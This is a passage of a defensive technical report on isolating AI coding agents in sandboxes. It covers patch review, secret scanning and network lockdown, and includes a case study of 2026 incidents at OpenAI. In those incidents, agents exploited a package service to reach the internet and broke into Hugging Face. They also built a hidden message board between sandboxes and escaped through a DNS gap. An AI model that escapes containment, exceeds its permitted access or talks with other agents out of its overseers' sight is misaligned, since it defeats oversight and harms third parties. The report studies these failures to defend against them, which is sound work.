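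A Git worktree, a second working directory attached to the same repository, may use fewer resources, but it shares the repository's stored history and branches. Claude Code lets commands in a worktree write to that shared data so that commits work, though it still protects the hooks and configuration. Any commit or branch that the code created therefore remains after the worktree is deleted.

NVIDIA accepts either a new sandbox for each task or a regular rebuild, such as once a week for a virtual machine. A weekly rebuild takes less work but lets a file from Monday's task affect every task until the next rebuild. It suits a developer who wants to prevent secrets and old code from accumulating, but it is too infrequent to separate the phases of one repair.

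Deleting the sandbox also doesn't remove anything that has already left it. A patch, a test report, a shared cache and the agent's conversation may all remain. If Claude saves notes for future sessions, any instruction hidden in them remains too.

### Exporting a patch and reviewing it

Exporting a patch instead of the whole workspace gives a reviewer much less to read. A patch of the project's tracked files leaves out Git's hooks, and it normally leaves out installed dependencies and compiled files, where changes would be hard to find. The developer has to apply the patch to a clean clone, because the omitted files remain a danger in the old workspace however careful the review was.

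Review works best on a short patch. In the repair example, a change to the editor settings would stand out because the task doesn't require it. A small change to a complicated build script is easy to miss, and so is an encoded password in a test file. Reviewers may also read only the code and overlook the commit message, branch name and pull request description, each of which can contain a secret.

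Claude Code on the web adds a check when the agent pushes code. According to Anthropic, the proxy that holds the user's GitHub credential verifies that the push goes only to the configured branch. This protects the project's other branches, but a secret in a permitted push still reaches the code host.

NVIDIA's guidance offers little help here because it leaves the risk of manipulated output to the user. That is understandable in a guide to sandboxes, but a team could follow all of NVIDIA's advice and still publish an altered build script.

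### Scanning outputs for secrets

A scanner searches the patch, logs and reports for known secrets or text that looks like a key. It helps catch accidental leaks, such as a failing test that prints its environment variables. If the operator gives the scanner the actual password, an exact search will find every unaltered copy. The scanner then has to run outside the sandbox because it holds the secret.

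Scanning is much weaker against deliberate theft because the code can encode or encrypt the information so that it no longer matches what the scanner looks for. Singh and Srinivasa's check for copied lines failed against an even simpler change. A credential scanner also misses stolen source code, which doesn't look like a key. NVIDIA's guidance doesn't include output scanning among its controls.

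Limiting the size and format of an output gives a firmer guarantee than searching it. If the repair task publishes a pass or fail result for each of 200 tests, the report can hold up to 200 bits, more than enough for a random 12-character password drawn from the 95 printable characters, which contains about 79. If the operator publishes only the number of tests that passed, the report has 201 possible values and can carry fewer than 8 bits per run. Lampson proposed the same kind of restriction for the bill. However, a reviewer who wants to know why a test failed needs the full report, which should then stay private.

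### Holding changes until someone approves them

Another approach is to keep a command's file changes out of the real project until someone accepts them, as Sandlock can do. This prevents an altered hook or script from running before review. Claude Code's ordinary prompts don't provide the same protection. When Claude Code runs sandboxed commands automatically, they can change project files without approval, even in the mode where edits by Claude's own tools require it. A developer who has approved every edit by Claude may therefore not have seen what the test suite changed.

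Held changes are easy to review for a single command but not for an installation that writes thousands of files. If the developer has to accept every change to continue, the approval means little. It is better to keep the installed packages in a disposable directory and ask the developer to approve only changes to the project's source.

Changes also need review before they are pushed, not just before they are merged. Many projects automatically build and test each new branch, so an altered build script may run on a networked server as soon as the branch arrives. The build service should run these branches without deployment keys, and preferably with the network closed during the tests.

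## OpenAI's research sandboxes: a package service that stayed reachable

With Claude Code, altered files can carry an attack past a closed network. A service that the sandbox can still contact may do the same, as OpenAI found in 2026 in its own research sandboxes, where it trains and tests its models. These are separate from Codex cloud. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company disabled internet access for some tasks but still let models install software through an internal package service that was itself connected to the internet.

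### What "no internet access" meant

Each run had its own container, with tools such as a shell, Python, a browser and a package installer. In a technical report from August 2026, OpenAI describes the network boundary as a separate control that was stricter for some workloads than for others. Some runs were supposed to have no internet access. Others could read web pages through a service called WebCache, which applied central rules.

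The sandboxes got packages from internal mirrors, including Artifactory, a commercial package manager that OpenAI hosted itself. Artifactory downloaded packages from outside and supplied them to the sandboxes, so no container had to contact a public registry. OpenAI used this setup to reduce direct outside access and make package installation more reliable.

The design was reasonable and stricter than letting every sandbox contact PyPI, but "no internet access" described only the sandbox's own connections. In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation used previously unknown flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet and then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

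### Reaching the internet through a permitted service

Each destination that an egress policy permits may have connections of its own. For any sandbox or service *x*, let D(*x*) be the set of destinations that *x* may contact. If *x* can misuse every service in that set, its possible reach is

T(*x*) = D(*x*) ∪ T(*v*₁) ∪ T(*v*₂) ∪ …,

where *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on are the services in D(*x*). Reachability is therefore transitive: the sandbox may be able to reach whatever its services can reach, and whatever their services can reach in turn.

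Suppose the operator in the repair example leaves only a package cache reachable during the tests. D(sandbox) then contains one internal address, but T(sandbox) includes the whole internet if the cache can contact any website. If a firewall lets the cache contact only PyPI, T(sandbox) contains just the cache and PyPI, so a flaw in the cache exposes much less.

T is a worst case, because a cache that works correctly forwards only valid package requests. Operators also have to rely on some service with wider access than the sandbox, such as the proxies at Tensorlake and Vercel. But a full package manager has many more features than a small proxy, and each one could contain a flaw.

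Lampson's rule of transitivity requires any service that a confined program calls to be either trusted or confined. OpenAI's package service needed internet access only to download packages, yet agents used it to reach unrelated hosts. Apparently nothing outside the service limited it to downloading packages, so the sandboxes' isolation depended on the service having no serious flaw.

After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory, removed a credential that many sandboxes shared, blocked the vulnerable paths it knew about and restricted the requests that agents could make. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, but the rebuilt service was still online and reachable, and by 8 July agents were using it to reach the internet again. The repairs dealt only with known flaws, while removing the service, as OpenAI did later in July, also protects against flaws that nobody has found.

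### A shared service connects separate sandboxes

OpenAI also meant to keep most of its agents isolated from one another. But many sandboxes shared a package service and a credential for it, and could store files there. From May 2026, agents left notes in the service for other agents, and the notes grew into a message board. According to OpenAI, the agents could at first do this with the shared credential, without exploiting a flaw.

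A link like this can cause a leak even if the shared service is offline. For two sandboxes *a* and *b*, let L(*a*, *b*) mean that code in *a* can store something where code in *b* can read it. A leak from *a* through *b* then requires

U(*a*) and R(*a*) and L(*a*, *b*) and N(*b*).

This is the formula for a delayed leak with two sandboxes instead of two phases, so closing the network in *a* again has no effect. At OpenAI, some runs were offline while others had web access through WebCache, and in May agents in both kinds of run wrote to the package service. In principle, an offline run could have passed data to an online one without either sandbox breaking its egress policy.

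Someone who takes control of a shared cache can also alter the packages that every other run receives. A hash check detects this only if the expected hash comes from outside the cache. A shared credential makes an investigation harder too, because it doesn't identify which run sent a request.

Read-only access and a separate credential for each run would remove most of these problems. A separate cache for each run would go further but require more storage and maintenance. Runs on the same computer would still share its hardware. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* reports that in a later OpenAI test, models in separate virtual machines exchanged made-up secrets through the processor's cache, a channel that no egress policy covers.

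### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. It blocked the sandboxes' access to the package service and later removed the service from this environment. It also required every workload there to run in a small virtual machine, and at first it denied all outbound access.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out the longer-term requirements in August. OpenAI designed the new controls so that compromising one workload or supporting service would not by itself give access to the internet or another internal network. It removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges. The requirement for stronger isolation also covers software that handles model outputs and could be compromised by them. A program that scores an agent's work might be an example, since it reads files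 that the agent wrote.

The technical report prohibits "direct or transitive" internet access for high-risk workloads, which means limiting T as well as D. OpenAI allows these workloads only a cached internet service, and only where a specific workflow needs it. Two separate layers enforce the restriction, one at the sandbox and one around the cluster of machines that runs the sandboxes. Other controls are meant to stop a workload or a compromised service from changing its own network boundary.

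Two layers help most when they don't fail for the same reason. If, for illustration, each layer has a 5% chance of containing a gap and the gaps are independent, the chance that both layers have one is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. Adding a 1% chance of a mistake that opens both at once, such as an error in a shared configuration file, raises the total to about 1.2%, most of it from the shared mistake.

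In the next failure, on 20 September, an agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot through a gap in DNS filtering. According to Diario TI, OpenAI responded by limiting lookups to approved domains and record types (the kinds of information a lookup can request) and by adding blocks in two independent layers. OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models and resumed it on 1 October.

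OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, announced offline environments for training and evaluation. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that agents keep their browsers and coding tools but use stored web pages instead of live sites. They can communicate only with authorised agents. In this report's terms, OpenAI completes the fetch phase before any agent starts work.

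Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI kept several outside connections for metrics, logging and authentication services. OpenAI then assigned teams of agents to attack its defences, and they found flaws in nearly all of these services. The agents could use those flaws to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI has since patched the services and tightened the network restrictions. This is stronger evidence for transitive reachability than the July incident, because it involves many services and OpenAI had already cut back its outside connections.

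ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes a more reassuring statement from OpenAI, that the agents found no route to the internet they could easily exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors. Both statements can be true, since the second doesn't cover routes that were difficult to use or that the monitors would have detected.

The policy was still in force on 18 November, when OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described training without live internet access. OpenAI now uses three layers of containment: sandboxes with restricted privileges, virtual machines, and network and cloud perimeters that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. It also monitors its models' behaviour because it concluded from the July incident that sandboxing alone can't contain highly capable models.

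### Applying per-phase permissions to the case

If OpenAI had installed each run's packages first and disconnected the package service before the agent started, the agent could not have reached the service while it worked. This would have removed the July route and, at least in that service, the message board. This is an inference from the design, not a tested result.

The order matters because the agents could install packages themselves. If OpenAI had withdrawn the service only after an agent finished installing packages, the agent could have misused it before then. Codex cloud avoids this by finishing setup before the model takes control.

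The table applies the same reasoning to several possible changes, each made without the others.

| Change | Route through the package service | Link between sandboxes through that service | Route through DNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install packages first, then withdraw the service | Closed | Closed | Open |
| Let the service contact only package registries | Limited to the registries | Open | Open |
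| Give each run its own copy of the service | Open | Closed | Open |
| Run each sandbox in a virtual machine | Open | Open | Open |
| Answer lookups only for approved names | Open | Open | Closed, apart from queries about those names |
| Block the internet at the edge of the cluster | Closed, unless the service is exempt | Open | Closed, unless the resolver is exempt |

Virtual machines make it harder for code to escape to the host, but they don't affect a service the sandbox is allowed to contact. If the package service sits inside the cluster and must download packages during the run, the operator has to exempt it from any block around the cluster, which reopens the route the block was meant to close.

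A proper fetch phase, which downloaded a task's files before the run, might also have removed one reason for agents to try to reach outside the sandbox. On 8 May, an agent received a spreadsheet task that was unintentionally impossible because it depended on linked files the agent couldn't download. The agent kept searching for a solution and eventually tried to reach outside resources through the package service, one of the few tools available to it.

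Preparing files would have helped less with the July evaluation, where many tasks were too hard. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. OpenAI is now also training its models to ask for clarification or stop safely when a task is broken or impossible.

### Whether the agents needed the package service

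The Stack quotes Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, who called the sandboxed agents' access to a caching proxy "entirely unnecessary". His argument is strong when applied to evaluations with fixed tasks, because the evaluator chooses the tasks in advance and can usually build the required software into the sandbox's image. OpenAI's later decision to remove the service also supports his view.

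The case is weaker when the agent has to choose its own tools, since nobody can install them all beforehand. Such a task needs a fresh sandbox or a download service outside the sandbox whenever the agent requests another package. OpenAI defends the original design as a balance between security and usefulness, based on how it understood the threat at the time. Replacing the design was slow, and in mid-August a significant number of workloads for Astra, OpenAI's next model, were still on hold until the company could move them to more secure environments.

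Full disconnection would cost far more than withdrawing a package service. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler's view that air-gapping data centres, or physically separating them from the internet, would require research teams to work on site around the world. He questioned whether the extra security would justify the expense. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer cited in the same article considered sandboxing harder than it sounds but tractable. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that OpenAI considers complete isolation unfeasible for now because some monitoring and testing need outside connections.

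The September failure is stronger evidence against relying on per-phase permissions, because withdrawing the package service would not have prevented it. An orchestrator can withdraw access to every destination on its list and still leave open a route that nobody listed. A DNS resolver is easy to forget because programs use it automatically and operators tend to think of it as part of the network rather than a destination.

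### Checking that lockdown is complete

The operator can find forgotten routes by listing every service the sandbox can still contact after lockdown, then everything those services can contact, and so on until the list stops growing. This gives T for the sandbox. In the repair example, a policy that supposedly blocks all network access during the tests might still leave a DNS resolver and a log collector reachable, and the collector might send its data to an outside company.

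Both are fairly easy to remove. The tests can look up any local names they need in a hosts file, without a resolver. The orchestrator can read the logs from outside, so the sandbox needs no connection to the collector. The program that reads those logs then needs its own isolation, because untrusted code may have written them.

The operator can then test the result from inside the sandbox, using a test program of their own before any untrusted code runs.

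| What the test program tries | Expected result after lockdown |
|---|---|
| An outside host, by name and by numerical address | No data arrives, over TCP or UDP |
| The DNS resolver | It doesn't answer, and no query reaches an outside name server |
| Package caches and web caches | No connection |
| The cloud metadata service | No connection and no credentials |
| Other sandboxes | No connection, and no shared storage that one can write and another can read |
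| Logging, metrics and authentication services | No connection |
| The interface that changes the sandbox's policy | No connection, and no key for it in the sandbox |
| A connection opened before lockdown | It no longer carries data |

As in the lockdown test for Tensorlake, the operator should check what arrives at their own server, and here also at their own name server. If a service has to stay reachable, the operator should run the same tests from that service too, because tests from the sandbox can pass while the service still has full internet access.

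These tests find configuration mistakes, but they can't rule out unknown flaws in a permitted service. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox before the July incident. It now runs teams of its strongest models that continuously try to reach the internet, escape security boundaries or contact agents in other sandboxes. One such campaign used hundreds of billions of tokens. Few operators could afford that, and removing a service is a much cheaper way to deal with its unknown flaws.

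Most of the evidence for the redesign comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in 2026. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but Diario TI reports that neither organisation had verified the fixes.

An operator who relies on monitoring should also test whether an alert stops the run. In September, OpenAI's monitoring detected the agent's behaviour in less than 15 minutes, but the automatic stop failed and someone had to cancel the run about two and a half hours later.

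A sandbox that passes every test can become reachable again without any change to its own policy, for example if someone gives a logging service a new outside connection. OpenAI warns that several seemingly unrelated changes, made over days or weeks, can together open a gap. The operator should therefore repeat the tests whenever the surrounding network or a permitted service changes.
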